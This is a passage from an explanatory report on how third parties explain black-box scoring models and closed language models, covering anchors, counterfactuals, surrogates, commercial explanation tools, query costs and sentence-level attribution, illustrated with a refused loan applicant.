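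The same problem is more obvious with images. A photograph with grey patches, or with half of another photograph pasted over it, is unlike anything a camera produces. Using grey to represent "nothing there" is also a choice, because the network still processes grey as a colour.

### Anchors: conditions that keep the decision the same

A linear explanation does not indicate how far it applies. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had also developed LIME, illustrate this in *Anchors* (2018) with two short film reviews. LIME's explanation of the first, which contains "not bad", gives the word "not" a positive weight. A reader who applied that weight to a review containing "not good" would mispredict the model's behaviour.

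They proposed a different kind of explanation, a rule that is enough to keep the output the same almost regardless of everything else. For the first review, the rule is that the words "not" and "bad" both appear. Two quantities describe a rule A:

precision = share of altered inputs satisfying A that get the same output as the original

coverage = share of all altered inputs that satisfy A

A rule counts as an anchor if its precision reaches a threshold, 0.95 in the paper's experiments. The tool returns the anchor with the highest coverage among those it finds.

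In the loan example, the search would begin with an empty rule and add one condition at a time. Suppose the tool first tries "debt of at least $20,000". It queries the model with altered files that meet this condition, and 90 percent score below 0.50. The others belong to people with high incomes. A precision of 0.90 is too low, so the tool adds "income of at most $30,000". If 99 percent of the files that meet both conditions score below 0.50, the rule is an anchor. The applicant can read it as a sufficient reason for the refusal, and another applicant can quickly see whether it applies to her.

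The tool decides how many queries to make as it goes. For a rule with a true precision of 0.95, a hundred queries leave a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is small enough to reject a much worse rule but too large to separate two close ones. The tool therefore uses an algorithm developed for finding the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. It keeps testing the leading rule and its closest rival until it can tell them apart, to within a set tolerance. Ribeiro and colleagues kept the ten best rules at each stage, and their explanations took from a few seconds to a few minutes.

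They also tried the method on loans from Lending Club, an online lender, with a model made of 400 decision trees. For one borrower, a FICO credit score of 649 or less was enough to anchor the prediction of a bad loan. For another, a score between 649 and 699 together with a loan of $5,400 to $10,000 anchored the prediction of a good loan.

Anchors become unwieldy near a decision boundary. A model gave one man in a census dataset a 0.57 probability of earning more than $50,000. Almost any change to his file reversed the prediction, so his anchor listed nine of his twelve characteristics, including his race, his country and his age bracket. Such a rule mostly shows that the case was close. Another drawback, according to the Alan Turing Institute, is that the tool has to divide continuous features into bands whose edges can be arbitrary.

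Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors and LIME explanations on 26 people who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The participants saw the model's predictions with explanations, then predicted its output for new cases or answered "I don't know". On the census data, all the predictions they made after seeing one anchor were correct, compared with 68.3 percent after one LIME explanation. But they made predictions in only 43.1 percent of cases with the anchor, compared with 89.2 percent with LIME. After a second explanation, anchors were no longer ahead on this dataset, with 87.4 percent of predictions correct compared with 89.9 percent for LIME. Anchors seem to help people recognise when an explanation doesn't apply, but they apply to fewer cases.

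For tabular data, the tool alters an input by keeping the features in the rule fixed and copying all the others from one real person's record. The copied features therefore fit with one another, but they may not fit with those in the rule. For images, the tool pastes the anchored patches onto other pictures. The network predicted "beagle" with more than 90 percent confidence even when the dog appeared underwater, in the sky or with a human body. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that these pictures are unrealistic, but the pictures show that the network does not need to see legs to recognise a beagle.

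*MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by storing rules from earlier explanations and adapting them to new inputs. This should help a lender more than an auditor doing a one-off review, because a lender explains thousands of similar decisions and has many earlier rules to reuse.

### Counterfactual search: the nearest file that would pass

Anchors give the applicant a reason for the refusal, while a counterfactual gives her a file that the lender would have approved. For her, one answer is already in the table of four scores: with a debt of $10,000 instead of $20,000, she would have scored 0.50. Wachter and colleagues turned the search for such files into an optimisation problem. Given the original file x and a target score y′, the tool looks for the new file x′ that minimises

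λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving far from the original. The tool increases λ until the new score is close enough to the target. It starts the search from several random points, which makes a poor solution less likely and often produces several counterfactuals to offer the applicant.

The hidden choice here is the distance d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, entrance exam score and earlier grade average. They then searched for the smallest change that would give a slightly below-average student an average prediction. Different ways of measuring distance gave this student quite different results:

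| Version | Race (coded 0 or 1) | Exam | Grade average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's actual file | 0 | 30.5 | 3.3 |
| Plain distance, no restrictions | −0.65 | 30.7 | 3.7 |
| Plain distance, race restricted to 0 or 1 | 0 | 31.2 | 4.4 |
| Changes measured relative to each feature's spread | 0 | 33.0 | 3.3 |

The first search produced a meaningless value for race, and the second produced a grade average above the usual maximum of 4.0. Grade averages cover a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a huge change in grades adds little to an unscaled distance. Dividing each change by the feature's standard deviation corrected this, and the advice became to improve the exam score and leave the grades alone. For a second dataset, on diabetes risk, Wachter and colleagues added up the absolute changes instead of using straight-line distance. This favours changing a few features over changing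 all of them slightly, and two of the three counterfactuals they print change only a patient's insulin level.

A gradient-based search needs to know how the score responds to a tiny change in each feature. A tool with only query access can estimate this by changing one feature at a time. With 30 features, this takes 31 queries per step, or 6,200 for a search of 200 steps. The method fails if the API returns only "approve" or "refuse", because a tiny change almost never alters the label. It also fails for features such as occupation, which can't be changed by a tiny amount. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reports that evolutionary methods are the most common choice for such features. These methods typically query a batch of altered inputs, keep those that come closest to approval with the fewest changes, recombine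 and alter them, and repeat. A hundred inputs per round over fifty rounds takes 5,000 queries.

Neither kind of search guarantees the nearest counterfactual. Artelt and colleagues collect proofs that finding it is NP-complete for neural networks and NP-hard for ensembles of decision trees, so there is almost certainly no efficient method that always works for these models. The problem is easy for a single decision tree. Artelt and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation for simple neural networks with yes-or-no inputs, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. These proofs assume access to the whole model, so having the weights does not remove the difficulty.

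This is less of a problem for a refusal letter than it sounds, because advice that involves more than three changes would probably be of little use to the applicant. If a file has 30 yes-or-no entries, there are over a billion possible files, but only 4,525 differ from hers in one, two or three entries, and a tool can query all of them. Artelt and colleagues similarly suggest that developers stop pursuing the closest counterfactual and look instead for one with reasonable properties, such as being plausible. Requiring plausibility can also make the search harder, though. For a perceptron, one of the simplest classifiers, finding the closest counterfactual is easy, but it becomes NP-complete if the result also has to satisfy a neural network that judges which files are realistic.

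*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) distinguishes five types of counterfactual and finds that nearly all existing tools produce the same one, a set of new values that would change the decision in a particular file. Another type identifies a part of the existing file where any change would alter the decision. In the paper's example, a model suggests an outing based on the weather and a friend's favourite activity. On a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, it suggests the mountains. Hot weather would change this to the beach and freezing weather to the cinema, so "because it is mild" is a reason of the second type. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it suggests the cinema. Hot weather would change that but mild weather would not, and no reason of the second type exists. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can guarantee this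 stronger kind of reason for every decision.

If the refused applicant is told "With a debt of $10,000 you would have passed", she can't assume that she would pass with a debt of $9,000, unless the model always gives higher scores for lower debts. And if the vendor retrains the model while she is paying off her debt, she may reach $10,000 and still be refused. Wachter and colleagues mention the possibility of freezing the model for people who have received such advice. Researchers have also developed counterfactuals designed to remain valid after plausible changes to the model, but computing the closest one is again NP-hard for neural networks.

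### Global surrogates: one simple model for everyone

The methods so far explain one decision at a time. A lender that wants to know how the vendor's model treats applicants in general can fit a single surrogate to it. Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Anchors*, trace this approach to Craven and Shavlik, who extracted decision trees from trained neural networks in 1996. The tool collects n input files, queries the model for each, and fits a readable model g, such as a small decision tree, by minimising

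Σ error(f(xᵢ), g(xᵢ)) + λ × size of g

It then measures fidelity on files it did not use for fitting. If n is 10,000, this takes twice as many queries as one LIME explanation with the original settings, but the lender can then read off an approximate reason for every later applicant without further queries.

The most important choice is where the n files come from. A surrogate fitted to random combinations of income, age and debt will use much of its limited complexity on combinations that no real applicant has. One fitted to real applicants describes them better but may fail for a new group of customers. Overall fidelity can also hide errors in the most important cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test files are far from the lender's threshold, and the surrogate gets all of them right but only half of the 100 close cases. Its fidelity is 95 percent, but it does no better than chance for the applicants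 who are most likely to dispute a refusal.

Like Rudin, Ribeiro and colleagues object that users cannot tell when a global surrogate is wrong. They instead build a general picture from local explanations, called anchors, chosen so that together they cover as many cases as possible. They tested this on a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be rearrested, using a program in place of a human reader. On average, a single anchor covered less than 5 percent of the test cases. Ten well-chosen anchors covered about half.

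## What do third-party explanation tools do in practice?

A lender that refuses hundreds of people a day can't run LIME or SHAP by hand for each one. Several companies therefore sell software that sits between a deployer's systems and a vendor's model, keeps records and produces explanations automatically. Raconteur's *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes such software for companies whose older systems store too little information to reconstruct a decision. The software tags each piece of data with its source, time and change history, and uses a consistent identifier to link a decision's inputs to its outputs.

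A full layer has a gateway, an explainer, a store of explanations and a report for staff or customers.

### A refused loan, step by step

Suppose the lender's system sends the 20-field file of the applicant who scored 583 to a gateway, a program that passes requests to the vendor's API. The gateway gives the file an identifier, forwards it, and stores exactly what it sent, the score that came back, the time, and the model version if the API reports one. The lender's own systems have to add the threshold of 600, because the vendor doesn't know it. CrowdStrike, a security company, sells a gateway for language models that inspects prompts and responses. Such a gateway doesn't record requests that employees send by another route.

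The explainer then sends the API altered copies of the file. With the default settings of Clarify, a tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS), comparing a 20-field file with one background file takes 2,088 copies. With a background score of 650, the result is the attribution from the earlier example: −48 for her loan applications, −31 for her credit history and +12 for her address. The gateway has to label these queries as tests, or the lender's statistics would include more than two thousand invented applicants for every real one.

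The store keeps the contributions under the same identifier, along with the background file and the software's settings. If the applicant complains a year later, the lender can show how it arrived at its explanation.

Finally, the layer produces a report for the loan officer and a letter for the applicant. *Point Explainability*, from the documentation of Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring and explanation software, describes a typical staff display. The display shows each contribution as a number and as a percentage of the sum of all contributions, ignoring their signs. The total here is 48 + 31 + 12 = 91, so the loan applications appear as −53%. An officer in a hurry could think they halved her score, when they lowered it by 48 points. The display can also hide the weaker contributions, and the visible ones then no longer add up to the gap of 67. The letter would state the largest negative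 contributions in ordinary language and should mention the threshold.

### Four products sold as explanation

Companies sell at least four different things as explanation, and only attribution software tests why a model gave an output. For example, if an applicant's score rises from 583 to 604 when the tool removes two loan applications from the input, the score depends on those applications. This is evidence about why the model gave that score, but it doesn't show how the model calculated it.

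Tracing software records the steps of an agent, which is a language model that carries out a task by calling other programs. The lender's agent might open the applicant's bank statements, request her score, look up the lending rules and draft a refusal. In announcing its plan to buy Fiddler, CrowdStrike (2026) compares the product to a flight recorder that can explain "exactly what an agent did and why". A trace is good evidence of what the agent did. It can also rule out some reasons, because bank statements that never reached the agent cannot have influenced its refusal. If they did reach it, the trace doesn't show whether they influenced the refusal. Some traces include reasoning that the model wrote during the task, but that text is a self-explanation and may not be faithful.

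Citation software links a language model's answer to documents that the system retrieved. The lender's chatbot might cite section 4 of the lending policy, and the applicant could check whether that section supports the answer. AWS's *Clarify availability change* lists a related product, a "contextual grounding check" that uses source data to reduce invented claims. A correct citation doesn't show that the document influenced the model, which might have given the same answer without it. To find out, someone would have to use attribution, by removing the document and asking the question again.

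The remaining product is a second language model that writes a rationale. *From Black Box to Glass Box*, an undated post by the monitoring company Arthur, reports work on natural-language explanations as an alternative to the dense scores of LIME and SHAP. If the second model receives the stored contributions, it can turn them into a readable letter, and the contributions remain the evidence. If it receives only the applicant's file and the refusal, its rationale is a guess based on how lenders usually decide, and it might cite her income as the reason even though the vendor's model ignores income.

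### What access the tools require

OmniXAI, an open-source library from Salesforce, suits a lender that can only query a vendor's model. The *OmniXAI* paper lists LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search among the methods that work on any black box, while Integrated Gradients, which follows the slope of the model's output, needs a network built in PyTorch or TensorFlow. To use the black-box methods, the lender could write a short function that sends each altered loan file to the vendor's API and returns the score.

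In its own demonstration, Salesforce trains a model to predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000, then plots the average prediction against age. Salesforce describes the plot as showing that income will increase between ages 20 and 45 and decrease afterwards, but the plot only shows how the model's average prediction changes with age. A lender that made the same mistake might tell an applicant that closing an account would make her more likely to repay, when closing it would only raise her score.

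Fiddler's SHAP methods also need only predictions, but according to Fiddler AI's *Surrogate Models*, the product's explanation features require a model on Fiddler's own servers. If a customer can't upload one, Fiddler builds a surrogate from the customer's data and offers "approximate explanations". Fiddler AI's *Explainability* uses the term "high-fidelity" only for models whose actual file the customer supplies. A lender that buys scores has no such file, but it could perhaps upload a small program that forwards queries to the vendor's API, if Fiddler's set-up and the vendor's contract both allow it.

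For a lending model, the column of true outcomes that Fiddler asks for records whether each borrower repaid. The lender knows this only for applicants it approved. If it supplies only their files, the surrogate learns least about the kind of applicant who is rejected and needs an explanation.

Microsoft's dashboard for Azure, its cloud service, uses a surrogate even when the customer has the model. Microsoft says it trains a LightGBM model, a collection of decision trees, to imitate the original, then runs a fast version of SHAP on the imitation. Microsoft calls the surrogate intrinsically interpretable, but the dashboard still uses SHAP to explain it. The resulting contributions add up to the surrogate's score, so if the surrogate gives the refused applicant 590 instead of 583, the dashboard explains a gap of 60 points and leaves the other seven unexplained.

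Other products explain models that run on the seller's platform. In AWS's *Configure a SageMaker Clarify Processing Job*, the customer names a model in SageMaker, AWS's service for building and hosting models. Clarify then creates a "shadow" copy of the model and queries it. Seldon's *Model Explanations* describes anchors and Kernel SHAP for models that customers deploy with Seldon's software. DataRobot, which sells tools for building and running models, can calculate SHAP values for a customer's own model, but according to its *SHAP insights*, the model first needs an environment to run in and a training dataset.

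DataRobot's *Monitor an external model with the monitoring agent* describes a different service for models hosted elsewhere. A software library writes data about each prediction to a buffer, and a separate program forwards it to DataRobot, which reports on accuracy, speed and drift (changes in the data over time). The lender could learn from these reports that scores fell in March, but not why this applicant received 583.

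### Who owns the tools in 2026

Two large cloud companies are withdrawing their explainers for scoring models. Google Cloud stopped adding features to Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down a year later. Google suggests SHAP and LIME as alternatives. AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can keep using it. AWS recommends the free SHAP library, which Clarify runs on, so new customers can still use the same method without the managed service. AWS also offers tools for evaluating language models, but says they do not replace explanations of predictive models.

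Free libraries depend on someone maintaining them. Ecosyste.ms, which catalogues open-source projects, recorded in spring 2025 that OmniXAI's code had last changed in July 2024. OpenTrain, a similar catalogue for research software, lists a change on 2 June 2026, though it could have been small.

Larger software companies are buying firms that monitor language models and agents. Dynatrace agreed to pay $915 million for Arize, according to ITPro's *Dynatrace acquires observability firm Arize in $915m deal*, and has since announced that the purchase is complete. Arize's open-source tool Phoenix and commercial product AX both continue. TechTarget's *Cisco Galileo buy reflects blurring lines in AI observability* reports that Cisco agreed to buy Galileo and expected to complete the deal by 25 July.

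CrowdStrike announced on 3 November 2026 that it had agreed to buy Fiddler. Exame's *CrowdStrike mira segurança da IA com compra de startups* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that puts the price at about $400 million, and says the deal had not yet closed. CrowdStrike plans to sell the product as Falcon Observe. The features it advertises are for agents, so a lender that uses Fiddler to explain credit scores has reason to ask how long CrowdStrike will support that use.

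There is little independent evidence of how many organisations use these tools or what results they get. Arthur cites a count by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, of more than 150 explanation tools published between 2015 and 2021, but that doesn't show how many are used. Buyers have paid large sums based on what they expect to sell, and Exame points out that CrowdStrike's plans are not independent evidence that the technology works. Steve Koelpin, who runs AI monitoring at a large company, told TechTarget that every enterprise already has too many dashboards and wondered whether Galileo would become another one that nobody wants to manage.

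Some of the harshest criticism comes from Merrill (2019), who ran ZestFinance, a company that sold its own explanation method. In *Testimony to the House Committee on Financial Services AI Task Force*, he said that most methods for understanding machine learning models "don't actually work". A ZestFinance white paper submitted with the testimony argues that a surrogate may be good enough to show which features matter overall, but will give very different results from the real model for individual people. Merrill also described a used-car lender whose model used a car's mileage and the borrower's state. Neither seemed to raise a discrimination problem, but together they predicted that a borrower was African-American and more likely to be denied. Listing each feature's contribution separately could easily miss this. Merrill reported that ZestFinance's customers approved 51 percent more personal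 loans without more defaults, but that is the company's own figure and concerns its scoring models, so it doesn't show that the explanations were right.

### Query costs and contract terms

Every altered file is another request to the vendor. AWS's *Synthetic dataset* gives Clarify's default number of requests for M features and B background files:

queries = B × min(2M + 2,048, 2^M − 2)

The second quantity in the brackets is the number of possible combinations, excluding the unaltered file and the background file. The table applies the formula to one refusal, using a hypothetical price of one cent per score and a hypothetical limit of ten requests a second.

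| Fields | Background files | Queries | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1,022 | 1.7 minutes | $10.22 |
| 20 | 1 | 2,088 | 3.5 minutes | $20.88 |
| 20 | 100 | 208,800 | 5.8 hours | $2,088 |

Even with a single background file, explaining a day's 300 refusals would take the API more than 17 hours. AWS warns that a request may time out before it finishes processing a large set of altered records. One Clarify user, lorenzwalthert (2022), reported on GitHub that a job took about 17 hours, though a single complaint is weak evidence of typical speeds. A surrogate is cheaper because the lender can fit it to scores it has already bought.

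Lenders can't test some vendors' services with altered files. If a credit bureau calculates the score from its own records, the lender sends only the applicant's name and address, so it has no income or debt figures to change.

A contract can also forbid the queries an explainer needs. To the vendor, these look much like an attempt to copy the model, since both involve sending thousands of slightly different inputs and recording the outputs. A global surrogate is itself a rough copy. Salesforce says people should not use OmniXAI to steal black-box models, and Arthur reports that companies worry about explanations helping competitors reverse-engineer their models. A clause against reverse engineering, automated testing or sharing scores with other companies could cover a lender's explanation layer. The lender has the best chance of negotiating an exception before it signs, when it can ask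 for a set number of test queries per refusal.

### Silent updates and hidden instructions

The vendor may change its model between the refusal and the explanation. Suppose the applicant complains after a week and the lender's explainer resubmits her file, which now scores 606. The new model would have approved her, so querying it can't reveal why the earlier one didn't. The lender can reduce this risk by explaining every refusal immediately, but it then pays for thousands of queries even when nobody complains.

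A version number helps only if the vendor changes it with every update, including updates to the software that prepares the data. The lender can run its own check by submitting the same 50 test files every morning. If the model normally gives the same file the same score, a different score means something has changed at the vendor's end. Monitoring real applicants' scores isn't enough, because those also shift when different people apply. The test could still miss an update that affects only files unlike those 50. The lender could also ask for a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of updates and keep old versions available for disputes.

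Products built on language models add a further obstacle because the vendor can put its own instructions, called a system prompt, before whatever the customer sends. Suppose the lender uses such a product to assess income documents, and the system prompt contains a hidden instruction to treat all self-employed income as unverified. An explainer can change the words in the applicant's documents and show that "self-employed" affects the result. But it can't vary the hidden instruction, so its explanation will leave that instruction out.

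A vendor may also route requests to different models, perhaps sending short ones to a cheaper model. When the explainer deletes half of a document, the shortened copy could then go to a different model from the one that assessed the original. The tool would attribute the whole difference between the two answers to the deleted words, even though part of it came from the change of model.

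## How is a closed language model's answer traced to its prompt?

Suppose the lender also uses a closed language model to read a 20-sentence report on the applicant's finances. The model answers, "Refuse. Her income is irregular." A tool can look for the sentences behind this answer much as it looked for the reasons behind the score of 583, by altering the input and comparing outputs. But it can't subtract one paragraph from another, as it can with scores. A language model may also answer the same prompt differently each time it runs. And removing words from the report may make it ungrammatical or change its meaning, whereas a loan file with a different debt figure is still a normal loan file.

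### Getting a number from text

The easiest case is an answer of one word. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, use the log-odds, which here would be

log-odds = log P("refuse") − log P("approve")

Suppose the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.80 and "approve" 0.10 given the whole report, but 0.30 and 0.60 respectively when the sentence about her income is removed. The log-odds of "refuse" over "approve" fall from 2.08 to −0.69, so that sentence has an attribution of 2.77.

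For a longer answer, the tool can keep the original wording fixed and measure how probable that wording is under each altered prompt. A language model produces one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Suppose an answer has four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.324. Removing the income sentence changes the probabilities to 0.3, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.0216, so the answer is fifteen times less likely and its log-probability drops by 2.71. The tool needs no repeated runs, because these probabilities don't depend on which answer the model happens to write.

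If the API returns only text, the tool has to get a new answer from the model for each altered prompt and measure how similar that answer is to the original one. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call any function that turns an answer into a number a scalarizer. One of theirs converts both answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compares the lists. Another uses a separate model to test whether one answer implies the other. In their experiments, some text-only scalarizers gave explanations close to those based on log-probabilities, though this depended on the model and the task.

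The choice of scalarizer determines which answers count as the same. "Refuse. Her income is irregular" and "Approve. Her income is regular" share most of their words, so a measure of general similarity might rate them as close even though the decisions are opposite.

Random variation is the other problem with text-only access. Suppose the tool runs the unaltered prompt five times, and the answers average 0.90 in similarity to the original answer. The average falls to 0.55 without sentence 7 and to 0.88 without sentence 12. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.10, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 0.06. The 0.35 drop for sentence 7 is therefore real, but the 0.02 drop for sentence 12 could easily be chance.

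### Which APIs return log-probabilities

Chlenski and colleagues report that, as of June 2026, the APIs for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens at each position, while those for the Claude and GPT-5 families returned none. A lender that moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 would have lost the cheaper and less noisy kind of explanation, so it is worth checking the vendor's documentation for the exact model before building a tool around log-probabilities.

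A short list of likely tokens is usually enough for a choice between "approve" and "refuse", but it is less useful for a whole sentence. If removing part of the report makes a word of the original answer very unlikely, that word may drop off the list, and the tool can't read its probability. This tends to happen when the removed part mattered most. Chlenski and colleagues expect many more missing values for open-ended answers than for the classification tasks they studied. The log-probability scalarizer of Monteiro Paes and colleagues assumes access to the model's probabilities for its entire vocabulary. Most of the tests described below therefore used open models, whose probabilities anyone can read in full.

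### Leaving out one sentence at a time

Leave-one-out ablation deletes each sentence in turn and records how far the number falls. For the 20-sentence report, this takes 21 queries, one for the full prompt and one for each deletion. With text-only access and five samples per prompt, it takes 105 queries.

The method fails when the report repeats a fact. Suppose sentences 4 and 15 both state that the applicant's income is irregular. Deleting either one doesn't change the answer because the other is still there, so both score zero even though together they caused the refusal. Testing every combination of sentences would reveal this, but 20 sentences have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations.

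Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. A report might read, "Her father guarantees the loan. Her brother moved out in May. He owes two months' rent." Without the middle sentence, the father appears to owe the rent. If the model's answer changes, the tool will credit the deleted sentence, when the real cause is the false statement that the deletion created. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, describe the same problem with pronouns and suggest that other ways of removing a sentence might avoid it. A tool could replace the sentence with a placeholder, for example, but this has the same drawback as greying out part of a photograph.

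Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid deletion altogether. Their score for a token is

A = log [ P(answer | prompt) / P(answer | prompt with that token unknown) ]

To calculate the lower probability, they average the answer's probability over every token that could have stood in that position, giving more weight to tokens that fit the surrounding text. The prompt keeps its length, and most of the weight falls on versions that make sense. But the calculation covers the whole vocabulary and needs the model's full probabilities. Shilpika and colleagues note that these are easy to get when people run the model themselves, but not through a vendor's API.

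### Leaving out random sets of sentences

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, deletes about half the sentences at random, measures the probability p of the original answer, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits a linear formula with one weight wⱼ per sentence by minimising

Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − w·vᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Here vᵢ is a list of ones and zeros showing which sentences the i-th prompt kept, and yᵢ is log(p / (1 − p)), which, unlike a probability, isn't limited to values between 0 and 1. The second term pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. This method is close to LIME, but it explains a different number and counts every altered prompt equally, however much of it is missing.

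The method gives some credit to repeated sentences. Suppose y is 2 when the report contains sentence 4, sentence 15 or both, and −2 when it contains neither. Whenever the tool keeps sentence 4, y is 2. When it deletes sentence 4, sentence 15 is also missing half the time, so y averages 0. Without the penalty term, each sentence would get a weight of 2, compared with zero under leave-one-out. But when both sentences are present, the formula predicts 3 instead of the true value, 2. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect larger errors when many sentences repeat the same information, and suggest testing the formula on a few altered prompts that the tool didn't use for fitting.

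In one ContextCite example, 32 altered prompts were enough for a context of 98 sentences. An ordinary regression would need at least 99 measurements to determine 98 weights and a constant. ContextCite needs fewer because it assumes only a few sentences matter. The number of prompts required grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. The assumption held in tests on summaries and question answering with two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. The assumption is weaker when the context is split into words instead of sentences, since an answer may depend on many words that also depend on one another.

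In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the number of queries by choosing each altered prompt based on the results so far. Their tool keeps a running estimate of each sentence's weight and its uncertainty. Before each query, it randomly draws a plausible set of weights and sends only the sentences whose drawn weight is positive. Most queries therefore focus on sentences that look important or whose weights are still uncertain.

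They compared the methods with 40 queries per answer on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several documents. Deleting the sentence their tool ranked first lowered the answer's average log-probability by 0.521, compared with 0.475 for SHAP and 0.429 for ContextCite. On news summaries, the drops were nearly equal for their tool (0.400) and SHAP (0.398). Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found ContextCite more accurate than SHAP, so the ranking seems to depend on the set-up.

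MExGen, the framework of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, also works when the API returns only text. One version fits a linear formula to a limited number of altered prompts, such as ten per sentence, and keeps them close to the original by changing only a few sentences in each. Another calculates a Shapley value for each sentence by varying only that sentence and its neighbours. With one neighbour on each side, this takes at most eight prompts per sentence, however long the original prompt is.

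MExGen can also start with whole sentences and then test the words within the important ones. If each of the 20 sentences has 15 words, leaving out one word at a time takes 301 queries. Leaving out one sentence at a time and then each word of the most important sentence takes 36. This shortcut can miss an important word in a sentence that looked unimportant as a whole.

The table compares the costs for the 20-sentence report at a hypothetical price of one cent per query. All counts include the original prompt.

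| Method | What it reads | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Log-probabilities | 21 | $0.21 |
| ContextCite with 32 altered prompts | Log-probabilities | 33 | $0.33 |
| Leave-one-out with five samples each | Text | 105 | $1.05 |
| MExGen regression with ten altered prompts per sentence | Text | 201 | $2.01 |
| Every combination of sentences | Either | 1,048,576 | $10,485.76 |

### gSMILE: comparing distributions of answers

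A single new answer may differ from the original by chance, so it makes sense to compare the distribution of answers each prompt produces. Dehghani, Akram and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, do this with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Suppose the original report leads to "refuse" in 80 percent of runs and "approve" in 20 percent, and an altered report leads to each in 50 percent. If the distance between the two answers is 1, the Wasserstein distance is 0.3, because 30 percent of the probability has moved from "refuse" to "approve". For longer answers, the distance between two texts depends on how different their meanings are.

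The remaining steps follow LIME, using distance in meaning to measure closeness. They produce a linear formula that uses the words present in a prompt to predict how far the answer shifts. A distance is never negative, so it doesn't show the direction of the shift. A word that pushed the model towards refusal can therefore get a similar score to one that pushed it towards approval. A lender that wants the reasons for a refusal would also have to read the new answers.

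### RoPE-LIME: a small open model scores the answer

gSMILE has to query the closed model for every altered prompt. Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, query it only once, to get the answer. They then give the prompt and the finished answer to a small open model on their own computer. The open model doesn't write anything. It calculates how probable the closed model's answer would be under each altered prompt, and since it is open, it provides all the probabilities that the closed model's API withholds. The tool fits a weighted linear formula to the resulting changes and converts the coefficients into shares that add up to 1. Since it ignores their signs, it can't separate reasons for a refusal from reasons against one either.

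In the first test, Picov and Goru took 50 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and labelled the five most influential words in each. They ran gSMILE on GPT-4o mini and RoPE-LIME on Qwen-8B, with 60 altered prompts per question.

| Method | Overlap with labels | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| gSMILE | 0.248 | 0.368 | 0.431 |
| RoPE-LIME | 0.364 | 0.508 | 0.563 |

The overlap is the number of words that both the tool and the labellers chose, divided by the number that either chose. F1 combines the share of the tool's choices that were right with the share of the labelled words it found. AUROC is the chance that a labelled word ranks above an unlabelled one, so guessing scores 0.5. RoPE-LIME's AUROC was only slightly better than guessing, and gSMILE's was worse.

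For longer prompts, Picov and Goru used HotpotQA, where people had marked the sentences that support each answer. On prompts with two or three sentences, RoPE-LIME had an F1 of 0.927, compared with 0.848 for leave-one-out. On prompts with nine to eleven sentences, the scores were 0.455 and 0.272. For each length, Picov and Goru report the best of several settings, which favors their method. Only 24 examples had twelve or more sentences, and on those the best setting scored 0.694 and the next best 0.476.

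Both tests scored the tools against human judgement of what ought to matter, so a tool would have lost points for correctly identifying a word that GPT-4o mini relied on but people consider irrelevant. The method also assumes that Qwen-8B depends on the same sentences as GPT-4o mini, and the tests can't show whether it does.

### A tool trained on the closed model's answers

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) trace answers to their prompts without needing log-probabilities or altered prompts when explaining an answer. They first collect 20,000 prompts with the closed model's answers and train a small network to give each pair a score, called an energy, that is low when the prompt and answer fit together. For contrast, they also train it on answers written by people or another language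 model, and on parts of answers paired with parts of the wrong prompts.

They then train a second network to explain any chosen sentence of an answer. It selects prompt sentences by minimising

E(selected sentences, answer) − E(remaining sentences, answer) + λ × amount selected

The selected sentences should fit the chosen part of the answer, the remaining sentences should not, and the selection should be short. Once trained, the tool explains an answer without another query.

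Rezaee and colleagues had a model write short biographies from lists of facts. To test whether the selected sentences mattered, they prompted the same model with only those sentences, and then with everything except them. A separate model judged how far each new text implied the original statement. If the selected sentences mattered, the first text should imply the statement much more strongly than the second.

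| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| LIME adapted to text-only access | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Energy-based method | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| Matching similar wording | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |

The energy-based method came close to LIME, which used 1,000 queries per prompt. Training the energy-based method takes 20,000 answers from the vendor's model, so it uses fewer queries than LIME overall after 20 prompts. Compared with leave-one-out, which used 105 queries per prompt, it takes about 190 prompts to save queries. A lender with 300 refusals a day would reach that number in less than a day. If the vendor updates its model, though, the lender may have to collect another 20,000 answers.

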